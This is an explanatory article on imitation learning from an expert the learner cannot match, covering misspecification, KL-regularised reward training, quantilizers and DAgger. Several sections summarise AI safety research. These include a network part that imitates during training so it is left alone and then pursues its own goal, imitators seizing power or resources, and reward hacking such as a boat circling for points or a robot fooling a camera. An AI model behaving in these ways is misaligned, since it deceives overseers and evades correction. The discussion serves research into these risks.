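# Learning from an expert one cannot match: which target to imitate

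## What it means to learn from an expert one cannot match

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of an expert performing it. Much of the theory assumes that the learner could, in principle, do everything it sees. When its body, senses or memory are too limited for that, copying the expert's best move can leave it worse off than a less ambitious move would, as also happens to people playing tennis.

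Professional tennis players hit hard and close to the lines, which works because they seldom miss. Simon Ramo, an engineer who co-founded the company TRW and called himself a mediocre player, counted points in expert and amateur matches. *The Loser's Game*, a text on investing, reports his finding that experts win about 80% of their points with good shots, while amateurs lose about 80% of theirs through mistakes. An amateur who aims for the lines therefore mostly gives points away, and would do better to return the ball and let the opponent make mistakes. Sports Illustrated's *If you must be mediocre at tennis* (1970) describes one of Ramo's substitutes for the professional's serve, the "micro-cannonball", which is not especially fast but lands in the box more often.

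Ramo's count shows where points come from, but it doesn't compare amateurs who play one way with amateurs who play the other, so it is only suggestive. A made-up example shows how the better of two shots can depend on the player's skill. Suppose a shot at the line wins the point whenever it lands, and an amateur lands it three times in ten. The amateur lands a plain return nine times in ten, and the opponent then loses the rally six times in ten. The amateur wins 30% of points with the line shot and 54% with the plain return. A professional who lands the line shot eight times in ten wins 80% of points with it and should keep hitting it, since against the same opponent even a return that never missed would win only 60%. The plain return is still the better shot for the amateur, even one who knows which shot the professional would choose and why.

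### Terms

The *expert* is the person or system whose behaviour the learner sees, and the *learner* is the agent that trains on that behaviour. The expert need not be human or perfect. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) allows for either a human operator or an existing control program, and Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, do not assume that the expert's behaviour is optimal. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations together with the expert's action in each. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, instead call the sequence a trajectory and use "demonstration" only for a single pair of situation and action.

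A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, for every situation, including those the expert did not meet during the demonstrations. The *policy class* is the set of all policies the learner can carry out. For a robot run by a neural network, the network's size and the robot's sensors and motors limit the class. A *reward function* is a rule that scores situations and actions to express a goal, such as staying near the centre of the lane or keeping to the speed limit.

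Two training methods come up repeatedly. One is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation by adjusting its policy to give the recorded actions the highest probability it can. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that the basic training of language models is a special case, in which the text so far is the situation and the next piece of text is the action. Good prediction does not ensure good performance. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that success also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the learner meets once it acts for itself.

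*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the expert's demonstrations, then trains a policy to score well on it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes asking how an expert solves a task from asking why the expert behaves that way, which is the question IRL addresses.

### Three sources of error

A trained learner usually does worse than its expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to three kinds of error. Optimisation error occurs when training fails to find the best policy in the policy class. Finite-sample error occurs when there are too few demonstrations to determine the expert's policy. Misspecification error occurs when the policy class does not contain the expert's policy.

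An expert is *realizable* if its policy π_E is in the learner's policy class Π, and the learning problem is *misspecified* if π_E ∉ Π.

More computation reduces the error from imperfect search, and more demonstrations reduce the error from small samples, but neither reduces the error from misspecification. Suppose a police officer is directing traffic by hand at a junction. Human drivers go when the officer waves them on and stop when the officer holds up a palm. A self-driving car's cameras cannot make out the gesture, so the two scenes look identical to it. If each scene occurs half the time, no rule available to the car agrees with the drivers in more than half the cases on average. Increasing the number of demonstrations from ten to ten million would give the car a much more accurate estimate of how often drivers go, but it still could not tell which gesture the officer was making. A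 longer search through the available rules would not help either, because none of them responds to the gesture.

Rohatgi and colleagues give the general form of the argument. They define the irreducible error as the smallest distance between the expert's behaviour and that of any policy in the class. Every training procedure has to return a policy in the class, so none can reduce the distance below this minimum.

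It is irreducible only for a given class. A better camera or a larger network enlarges the class and may bring the expert within it. A learner can also end up well above the minimum. How far above depends on the training method, which is the focus of much of the research. "Unlimited data" has to mean data from the conditions in which the learner will work. Goel and colleagues point out that if the situations at test time never occurred in training, even infinitely many demonstrations leave the expert's actions there undetermined. They are concerned with changed surroundings, which can make a learner fail even when it has every ability the expert has.

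Theorists have often assumed realizability, meaning that the learner can reproduce the expert's policy exactly. An exact copy scores the same as the expert on every reward function, so nobody has to choose between copying the expert and doing as well as the expert. Under misspecification, when the learner cannot reproduce the expert's policy, these two goals can favor different policies. Learning can still work in this setting. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) observes that language models perform well even though the people who wrote their training text probably lie outside any reasonable policy class.

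### Why an expert may be out of reach

At least five kinds of shortfall can put an expert's policy outside the learner's class.

- Body: a humanoid robot may lack the power to jump as high as a basketball player who dunks the ball.
- Senses: a robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole and then fail to insert it as deftly as a person would, for want of a sense of touch.
- Knowledge: engineers often train a walking robot on an expert policy that had access to facts available only inside a simulator, which the robot cannot observe in the real world.
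- Capacity: a small language model may be unable to represent the behaviour of the large one whose outputs it trains on, a procedure known as *distillation*.
- Reliability over many steps: a chess player may be able to make every move in a computer's recommended line and still be very unlikely to find them all in a row.

The first three examples come from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues and the fourth from Rohatgi and colleagues. The categories overlap. The officer's gesture at the junction, for example, is both a failure of eyesight and a case of *privileged information*, which is information that the expert uses and the learner does not have. Even two robots of the same design can differ, because wear and manufacturing faults change the lengths of their limbs, so one robot may not be able to reproduce exactly a demonstration recorded on the other.

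Reliability differs from the others in the list because no single step is beyond the learner. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, describe a familiar example in which players take a move that a chess engine recommends and then find that they cannot follow it up. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, offers a simple model of this difficulty. The player's chance of picking the best move is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ is roughly the smallest difference the player can notice. The chance of getting through a whole line is the product of these chances over its steps.

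Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. In a hypothetical line of eight half-moves, four by each side, suppose each step offers two moves and one is better by half a pawn. The expert picks the better move about 99% of the time at each step and gets through the whole line without a mistake about 95% of the time. The beginner picks it 62% of the time and gets through about 2% of the time. These figures come from a model. Barthelemy took his positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship and assigned the skill levels himself, without watching beginners play them. Whatever the exact values, the chances of choosing correctly at each step multiply over the line. A player who sometimes errs cannot carry out a policy that requires never erring, so the engine's policy is outside the class of policies that player can follow, even though each of its moves is easy to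 make.

### What the learner might aim at

When a learner cannot match the expert, someone has to decide what it should try to do, because the demonstrations alone do not determine this. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that some tasks require the expert's precise path, while others allow a different path to a similar end result. Researchers have pursued at least five targets, and the example of the robot that watches a basketball player dunk can help compare them.

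- The closest copy: the learner matches the expert's actions as nearly as it can, so the robot runs up and jumps like the player, even if its hand ends up below the rim.
- The expert's goal: the learner works out what the expert was trying to achieve and pursues that by its own means, so the robot tries to put the ball through the hoop in whatever way it can.
- The best feasible policy: the learner looks for the best policy within its own class by a stated standard, and the robot might settle on a layup, a shot released close to the basket that needs less height.
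- A changed demonstration: somebody alters or selects the demonstrations until they show something the learner can do, and the robot then copies those.
- Stopping or asking: the learner acts only where its training supports it and otherwise halts or turns to the expert for help, so the robot keeps hold of the ball.

Researchers have studied each of these options. Gavenski and colleagues define imitation learning as making the closest copy, by minimising the difference between the teacher's actions and the learner's over the recorded situations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define the best feasible policy as the one with the smallest shortfall against the expert under the reward function least favourable to the learner, and they give an algorithm for finding it. Work on changed demonstrations includes a method, summarised in *Learning from Observation* (2025), that scores each demonstration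 by how closely the learner could follow it in its own body. Goel and colleagues study stopping, using the example of a self-driving car that has only seen dry, sunny roads and pulls over in a blizzard. When the learner asks for help, the expert usually supplies corrections in situations that the learner's own actions have led to.

These targets sometimes overlap. Which feasible policy is best depends on the standard. If the standard is closeness to the expert's actions, the best feasible policy is the closest copy. If it is the expert's true reward function, a learner that pursues the expert's goal would reach the best feasible policy, provided it inferred the goal correctly and searched its own options thoroughly. In practice it may infer the wrong goal or search badly. It may also take the expert's first step towards the right goal without being able to complete the rest. This last problem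 concerns *follow-through*, meaning what an agent does after the step being judged. Moral philosophers disagree about how follow-through affects what one ought to do. Possibilists hold that one ought to do an act if it is part of the best course one could take, whereas actualists hold that one ought to do the act that would turn out best given how one would actually behave afterwards.

Learning from an expert one cannot match differs from learning from a poor demonstrator, whom the learner could surpass. An expert's records may contain mistakes, and *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that methods ignoring this possibility will reproduce them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe techniques that adjust the expert's influence according to how reliable the data seem. In both problems the learner may do well to depart from what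 it saw, either because the demonstrations are flawed or, when the expert is unreachable, because of the learner's own limits.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the learner would still have reason to act differently if it had the expert's body, senses, knowledge and steadiness. An amateur with a professional's arm should aim for the line, as the professional does. But a car with a human driver's eyes would still have reason not to copy the driver's late braking. One set of demonstrations can easily contain both problems, since the driver who brakes late may also understand the officer's wave when the car does not. The car then has to brake better than the driver even though it can't read the wave as well.

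## The closest possible copy, and why it can be the wrong target

The closest copy is the simplest target to state, and much of machine learning aims at it. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and that translation systems copy human translators. But in an undated essay, *Against mimicry*, he argues that copying can go badly wrong when the learner can't copy exactly. His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks.

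### The block-stacking robot

A human stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot imitating the human can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in almost exactly the same way as the human. Christiano argues that, on many natural definitions of the best copy, the best copy fails every time. Collapsing the pile is the only behavior the robot and the human share. The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the human never does.

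He gives three reasons but no calculations. A robot that always fails is the most likely to do what the human does, has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human, and is the hardest to tell apart from the human. His percentages are enough to check these claims. We can treat each trial as a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse, and let q be the robot's chance of a collapse. The human's probabilities for the three outcomes are 0.95, 0 and 0.05, and the robot's are 0, 1 − q and q.

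If the human and the robot each make one independent attempt, the attempts match only when both piles collapse. The probability of that is 0.05q, which peaks at 5% when q = 1.

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from a distribution P to a distribution Q is Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It measures, in nats, how much evidence an outcome from P provides, on average, that P rather than Q produced it. If P sometimes produces an outcome that Q never does, the divergence is infinite, because that outcome would rule out Q. A robot that ever stacks slowly does something the human never does, so the divergence from robot to human is infinite for every q below 1. At q = 1 it drops to ln 20, about 3.0 nats, as Christiano's argument requires. The divergence from human to robot is infinite for every q, because the human stacks fast and the robot never can.

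Behaviour cloning gives the recorded actions the highest possible probability, which is equivalent to minimising the divergence from human to robot. If the robot can never stack fast, that divergence is infinite for every q, so no q is better than another. It becomes finite if the robot can manage a fast stack by luck once in a million trials. The robot then has to divide the rest of its probability between collapsing and stacking slowly. The records include collapses but no slow stacks, so giving any probability to slow stacks worsens the score, and the best q is 0.999999. This example treats a whole trial as one action. Real behaviour cloning usually scores individual movements, so an actual robot might instead fail because it moves at the human's speed and drops the blocks.

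Christiano's claim about telling the two apart depends on how the judge is scored. Suppose a judge sees one trial, equally likely to be the human's or the robot's, and must name which. If the pile is standing, its timing reveals the answer. If the pile fell, and the robot fails more often than the human, the judge should say "robot", and will be wrong only about the 5% of human trials that collapse. The judge is therefore right 97.5% of the time for every robot failure rate q from 0.05 up, whether the robot fails one time in twenty or always. The corresponding measure is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which stays at 0.95 over that range.

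A judge who has to state a probability, and who is penalized logarithmically for misplaced confidence, does find the always-failing robot hardest to tell from the expert. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to an even mixture of the two, measures how well this judge can tell them apart. It falls steadily from 0.693 at q = 0 to 0.593 at q = 1, because more trials leave the judge with a little doubt as q rises.

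| Measure | q = 0 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that two trials match | 0 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| KL divergence, robot to human | infinite | infinite | infinite | 3.0 |
| KL divergence, human to robot | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.609 | 0.593 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
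| Piles the robot completes | 100% | 95% | 50% | 0 |

So Christiano's conclusion holds, except that there is a tie where he claims a clear winner. The robot that completes every pile does not come out ahead on any measure in the table.

The result also holds for a less extreme human, who stacks fast 94% of the time, stacks slowly 1% of the time, and fails 5% of the time. The robot cannot stack fast, so minimising the KL divergence from robot to human makes it keep the human's ratio of five collapses to every slow stack. It therefore completes one pile in six, although it could complete them all.

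### What goes into the record

If the trainer records only whether the pile stood, the robot's slow stack and the human's fast one count as the same outcome. The robot can then match the human exactly by knocking the blocks over on purpose in one trial out of twenty, even if it could stack them every time. Every divergence above falls to zero at this point, q = 0.05.

The chance that two trials match gives a different answer on this shorter record. It is 95% for a robot that never fails and 90.5% for one that fails as often as the human, because the human nearly always succeeds and a robot that always succeeds matches those trials most often. Scoring the robot on completed piles also gives q = 0, whether or not the record includes the times.

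A trainer could instead keep the times and use a measure that treats some mismatches as smaller than others. One such measure assigns a distance to each pair of outcomes, then finds the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, counting each movement as the probability moved times the distance. Suppose fast and slow are 1 apart, and a collapse is 5 from either. A robot that always fails then scores 4.75, one that never fails scores 1.2, and one that fails 5% of the time scores 0.95, the lowest score it can get. That is a large improvement, though the robot still copies the human's clumsiness. It works because the trainer has said how much a delay matters compared with a collapse, which partly states the goal. This is easy for blocks, but nobody has a good measure of how far apart two written answers to a question are.

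### The promise of a safe copy

Someone might accept a poor copy because it seems safe. Christiano uses the term "copycat" for a machine that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the user would never scheme to take over the world, the machine won't either, and the reason is easy to follow.

Christiano thinks several objections to the copycat can be answered. The user isn't in the machine's situation, but could operate the machine by remote control, so that both produce the same kind of output. If the user is bad at the task, another AI system could help with the basic motions while the user provides the demonstrations. If prediction seems an indirect way to solve a problem, the predictor can use a planning algorithm to work out what a person would plan.

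He can't answer the objection that copying is inexact. If the machine cannot match the human, its behavior depends on how it approximates the human, and we can no longer promise that it will do nothing the human wouldn't do. He adds that the user wouldn't want that promise kept anyway. A robot that always fails to stack keeps the promise but is useless. The user would prefer one that stacks slowly, even though it breaks the promise.

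Christiano's fallback is to have the machine maximize a score. The score could be for outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or it could be a rater's score for how well the machine's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Either could give the slow stack full credit. Christiano calls this sensible and the only response that people really understand, but he keeps looking for ways to repair direct imitation because maximization has its own problems. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects some of them. A program learning a boat-racing game learned to maximize its score by circling to hit a single boost, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew long legs and fell over. A block-stacking robot whose rater watched through one camera might learn to arrange the blocks so that they only looked stacked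 from that side.

### How good the copy has to be

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think that copying humans makes at least the worst outcome very unlikely. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they argue, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A machine that gained control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell from a human, and an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans too well for that.

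The argument assumes that the copy is good. If the KL divergence from human to learner is D nats per decision, the learner's chance of doing something the human never does is at most 1 − e^(−D) per decision. A divergence of 0.01 allows a chance of about 1%, which would still make at least one such action nearly certain over a thousand decisions. An infinite divergence, like the block-stacking robot's, allows a chance of 100%, so the bound gives no protection.

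However, most things that a human never does, such as slow stacking, are harmless. Taking over the world would presumably require a long series of skilled departures from human behaviour, all serving the same end, and random copying errors are unlikely to produce one. The argument can therefore hold even for a fairly poor copy, if its errors don't work toward a common end. Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut describe ways the errors could come to do so.

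David Krueger objects that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might settle on the simpler idea and plan far more ruthlessly than any person. The objection applies most directly to a learner of limited capacity. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense that includes seizing control to make sure of the goal, so the data count heavily against that explanation. They add that if a small change to the imitator's explanation would fit the data better, an advanced algorithm will likely make it. That is convincing for a learner that can represent the better explanation, but a misspecified learner may have no such change available. In an online discussion, Krueger called the point about the data a very good argument, but worried that a neural network might discover planning in general before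 it learns the limits and habits of human planning, and could be dangerous in between.

Another objection, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, applies even if the copy is excellent throughout training. Part of the network might have a goal of its own and imitate people so that training leaves it alone, then act on that goal once the system is in use. Good imitation in training would then be no evidence of good imitation later. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would come to believe that it lives in a lasting world outside the calculation. They also argue that its only job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually remove the scheming part. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

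Cohen and Hutter's answers to the remaining objections depend less on the copy's quality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that an imitator must contain a planner, because people plan, and that the planner might seek power. Cohen and Hutter answer that the planner's plan is only used to predict a person, and that Yudkowsky hasn't shown why the imitator would carry it out. Yudkowsky also suggested that whatever directs the imitator's attention might seize resources in order to predict better. They reply that its choices have only ever affected a calculation, so the simplest belief for it to hold is that they affect nothing else. Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that takes itself to be the superintelligence in a story and acts the part. They point out that a human author can write that a character conquers the world but can't write a plan that would work. Christiano's own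 objection is that intelligent beings might feed the predictor human-looking data so that they can later slip in a harmful "mistake". Cohen and Hutter think a predictor would find it simpler to explain the data without such beings.

On balance, Cohen and Hutter make a good case about a capable imitator that only imitates, in conditions its training covers. They say much less about a learner that cannot fit the human's behaviour, and they explicitly exclude systems trained to plan for long-term reward.

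### Adding a reward to an imperfect copy

Developers of language models usually add a reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the common procedure, in which a developer takes a base model trained on text and looks for a policy that earns a high reward while staying close to the base model. The usual penalty for moving away is the KL divergence from the new policy to the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best trades off reward against this penalty, which gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β), where π₀ is the base model, R is the reward and β sets the weight of the penalty.

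If the base model gives a response zero probability, training with a reward can't change that. So if the base model exactly matched the human stacker, who never stacks slowly, no reward could get the robot to stack slowly. If the base model is instead an imperfect copy that stacks slowly once in a thousand trials and fails in the rest, a reward can make the robot useful by building on the copy's error. With a reward of 1 for a completed pile and β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of the slow stack by e^10, about 22,000, and the robot completes 96% of its piles. The same kind of error can also give some probability to other behavior that happens to score well, and the reward would make that behavior more likely too.

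*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to an imitator of a trusted person without staying close to that person. Suppose the person never does a certain act, the imitator gives it a tiny probability, and the policy behaves exactly like the imitator. The divergence from person to imitator is tiny and the divergence from policy to imitator is zero, but the divergence from policy to person is infinite.

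They also prove a more worrying result about an idealised Bayesian predictor. When something happens that isn't in its data, the predictor still gives some probability to the person responding with a simple new behaviour. A policy can then get close to the maximum reward while keeping its KL divergence from the predictor below a limit. That limit depends on how short a description of the reward and the new event can be, among other things. It doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data or on how safely the person behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still new, and it does so extremely slowly.

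To test whether something like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, with the language model Mixtral-8x7B writing the student's. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. It could depart from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). With the 20-nat limit, the agent used much of that allowance at the start to switch to saying nothing. Staying silent then required little further departure from Mixtral, and an empty reply from the student still scored 0.5 out of 1. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

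These were small experiments, with three runs at the larger allowance and four at the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because its agent had learned too little. They also say the results don't confirm the theory's claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. Still, an allowance of 10 nats corresponds roughly to a factor of 22,000, and they doubt that one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral was trained on had a teacher who kept silent like that. If they are right, the agent behaved very differently from the people in those conversations even though it stayed close to the copy.

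A limit on total variation would be a worse constraint than a limit on KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the reward, even if the base is a perfect copy of a trusted person. With a limit of 1%, an agent could, about once in a hundred times, do something disastrous that the person never does. If the KL divergence from agent to person is finite, the agent can never do it.

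As a remedy, they propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any of its plausible models of the person. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. They sum this up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". With high probability, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person. But the proof again assumes realizability, meaning that the imitator's candidate models include a correct model of the person. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

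### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, another way to improve on human behaviour while staying close to it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10%, in proportion to their base probabilities.

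If D(a) is the base probability of an action and t is the fraction kept, the quantilizer takes that action with probability at most D(a)/t. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/t times that of the base distribution, provided harm is never negative. Keeping the top 10% multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and keeping the top 1% by at most 100. Suppose a person takes some disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions, and a faulty utility function ranks it highest. A maximizer would take it whenever it was available, while a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% would take it once in 1,000 decisions.

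The bound also shows why quantilizing doesn't help the block-stacking robot when the human never stacks slowly. D is then zero for the slow stack, so the quantilizer can't choose it for any t, and the only thing the human does that the robot can also do is fail. Quantilizing does help if the human stacks slowly 1% of the time. The feasible part of that human's behaviour has five collapses for every slow stack, so a quantilizer that keeps the top sixth of it would complete every pile.

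Carey works out when a quantilizer beats plain copying or maximizing. He supposes that the true reward is the stated reward plus an unstated part, and that the demonstrations do tolerably well on the unstated part. If the unstated part can lower the total without limit but raise it only so far, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If it can lower the total only so far, either copying or maximizing has the best guarantee. If it can raise or lower the total without limit, only exact copying has any guarantee.

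Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. A hopping robot, for instance, earned reward for leaning forward. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks because the maximizers exploited the faulty rewards. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer that kept the top 1% did clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, a car on a hill and a pinball game. Only the pinball task met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which seems generous given these results.

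*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea without a human. The agent picks at random among the states where the observed reward is high. If the observed reward is false in at most 0.1% of states, and the agent can stay in any state, its average loss is at most about 0.06, where 1 is the greatest possible reward.

MIRI acknowledges that Taylor's proposal has gaps. It depends heavily on the base distribution, and ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the increases in probability multiply across steps. An agent that samples from the top 10% of actions at each of three steps can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. Carey cloned only the highest-scoring demonstrations,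 which approximates a quantilizer without the exact bound.

Best-of-N sampling is a roughly similar method that is easy to run. The system draws N answers from a language model and returns the one that a learned score ranks highest, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the model alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that this still goes wrong when the score is accurate only for typical answers. The limit is also relative to the model's own probabilities, so whatever the model gets wrong about people carries over.

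### Copying a human with AI assistants

One could ask why the robot should be stuck. If its arm is slow, a person operating it by remote control would also be slow, and the records would contain slow stacks. If its model is too small, the developer could build a bigger one. When readers raised this, Christiano answered that he had mostly been thinking of a different expert, an *amplified* human, who is a person working with AI assistants.

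In his scheme, a developer trains a model to imitate the person together with the assistants, then replaces the assistants with copies of that model. This makes the team more capable, so the developer trains another model to imitate it and repeats the process. If the team keeps improving, a model of any fixed size will eventually lack the capacity to copy it. Like the robot, the model may then be unable to produce the team's best answers but still able to produce the team's occasional bad ones. Remote control doesn't help, because the shortfall is in the model's capacity. A bigger model helps only temporarily, because it also makes a more capable assistant and so a more capable team.

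The team could grade the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy, so that a good answer of a kind the team would never write can still earn credit. But a model trained on those grades might learn to exploit weaknesses in the graders. In discussing this risk, Christiano mentioned quantilizing, a KL penalty that keeps the model near an attempted imitation, and a proposal in which the human adapts to the machine. He thought these were tricky but possibly helpful. His bigger concern was that the weaknesses need fixing anyway, because a competitive system has to be able to search through many actions for the one with the highest score, and the amplified team does such searches itself.

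His correspondent thought the team's searches would be safer because the team knows the particular situation, and can decide how many options to test and which ones might trigger a flaw in the scoring. A training algorithm follows rules that its designer fixed beforehand for every situation. This seems a reasonable argument for leaving the search to the team, but it doesn't address Christiano's claim that the weaknesses must be removed either way.

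Yudkowsky objects more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that he can't see any concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts work at once. Christiano hopes to address the graders' weaknesses with a further process, "security amplification", meant to make the team harder to fool than the person in it. By his own account, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training could add new ones, and the model might lack the capacity to represent a secure policy even if the team demonstrated one.

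## Small errors over many steps, and whose follow-through counts

The block-stacking calculation treated a whole trial as one action. Most tasks take many actions, and each affects what the learner faces next. A learner driver who drifts toward the kerb has to steer from a position good drivers are rarely in, so recordings of good drivers contain few examples of how to get back. One mistake can therefore lead to others, which researchers call *compounding error*.

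### Why the loss can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning worsens with the square of the number of steps. The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert meets, the learner departs from the expert's action with probability e at each step. Until its first mistake, the learner is where the expert would have been, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most e. After that, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case it pays 1 for every step that remains, so a first mistake at step t costs up to T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives at most

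e(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of eT². If e is only an average and the mistakes cluster at the start, the total can reach eT² itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, accordingly state the bound as J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²e, where J is a policy's expected total cost.

A learner that has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers loses about 37 steps out of 100 on average, while one that recovers immediately loses one. Over 10 steps, the learner that never recovers loses about half a step, so its loss grows about 70 times when the task becomes ten times as long.

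Even a less drastic worst case can be serious. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. By his formula, a program that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item makes about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions when it works from its own output.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how small errors build up in self-driving cars. A person who is braking usually goes on braking, so a driver's last action predicts the next one almost perfectly. A car that learns to repeat its last action will score well on recorded drives, but on the road, if it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. Other researchers had attributed this to the car mistaking the cause of the driver's actions. Spencer and colleagues argue that, when the records include everything that influenced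 the driver, the problem comes from too little data or from misspecification. The learner's few errors then occur where they lead to more errors.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets itself into. They call the method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record, as in behaviour cloning.
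2. The learner performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For every situation the learner reached, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
5. The trainer repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

To see why this helps, let e now be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. In one run, the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. In another, the expert takes over one step earlier. The two runs differ only if the learner errs at step t. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the expected costs differ by at most u times the chance of that error. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTe. DAgger comes close to this bound after a number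 of rounds roughly proportional to uT, where e is now the error rate of the best policy in the class on the situations collected.

u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is then no better than behaviour cloning's.

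One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the steering, and the learner was a linear rule that took a shrunken image of the screen as input. With behaviour cloning, more data did not reduce the falls, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart never fell.

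DAgger's second test is closer to the case of an expert the learner cannot match. The expert was a planning program for the game Super Mario Bros. that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner saw only features of the current and recent images. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and its records did not cover standing right up against one. DAgger's best version travelled about 3,030 units on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units. So the learner could improve a great deal by practising under an expert it couldn't match, though it still failed to complete many stages.

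DAgger helps less when mistakes have little effect on later situations. In a handwriting recognition test, where the only earlier prediction used as input was the previous letter, it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

The method is also hard for a human expert to carry out well because, as Spencer and colleagues point out, the expert has to give a machine quick commands without feeling their effect.

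### When the demonstrations are enough

Spencer and colleagues ask when a learner can avoid the quadratic loss without further help from the expert. They distinguish three regimes. The "Goldilocks" regime depends on C, the largest ratio of how often the learner visits a situation to how often the expert does. C is infinite if the learner reaches a situation that the expert never visits.

| Regime | Is the expert realizable? | Is C finite? | Loss under behaviour cloning | What helps |
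| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Near zero with enough data | More data and a broad policy class |
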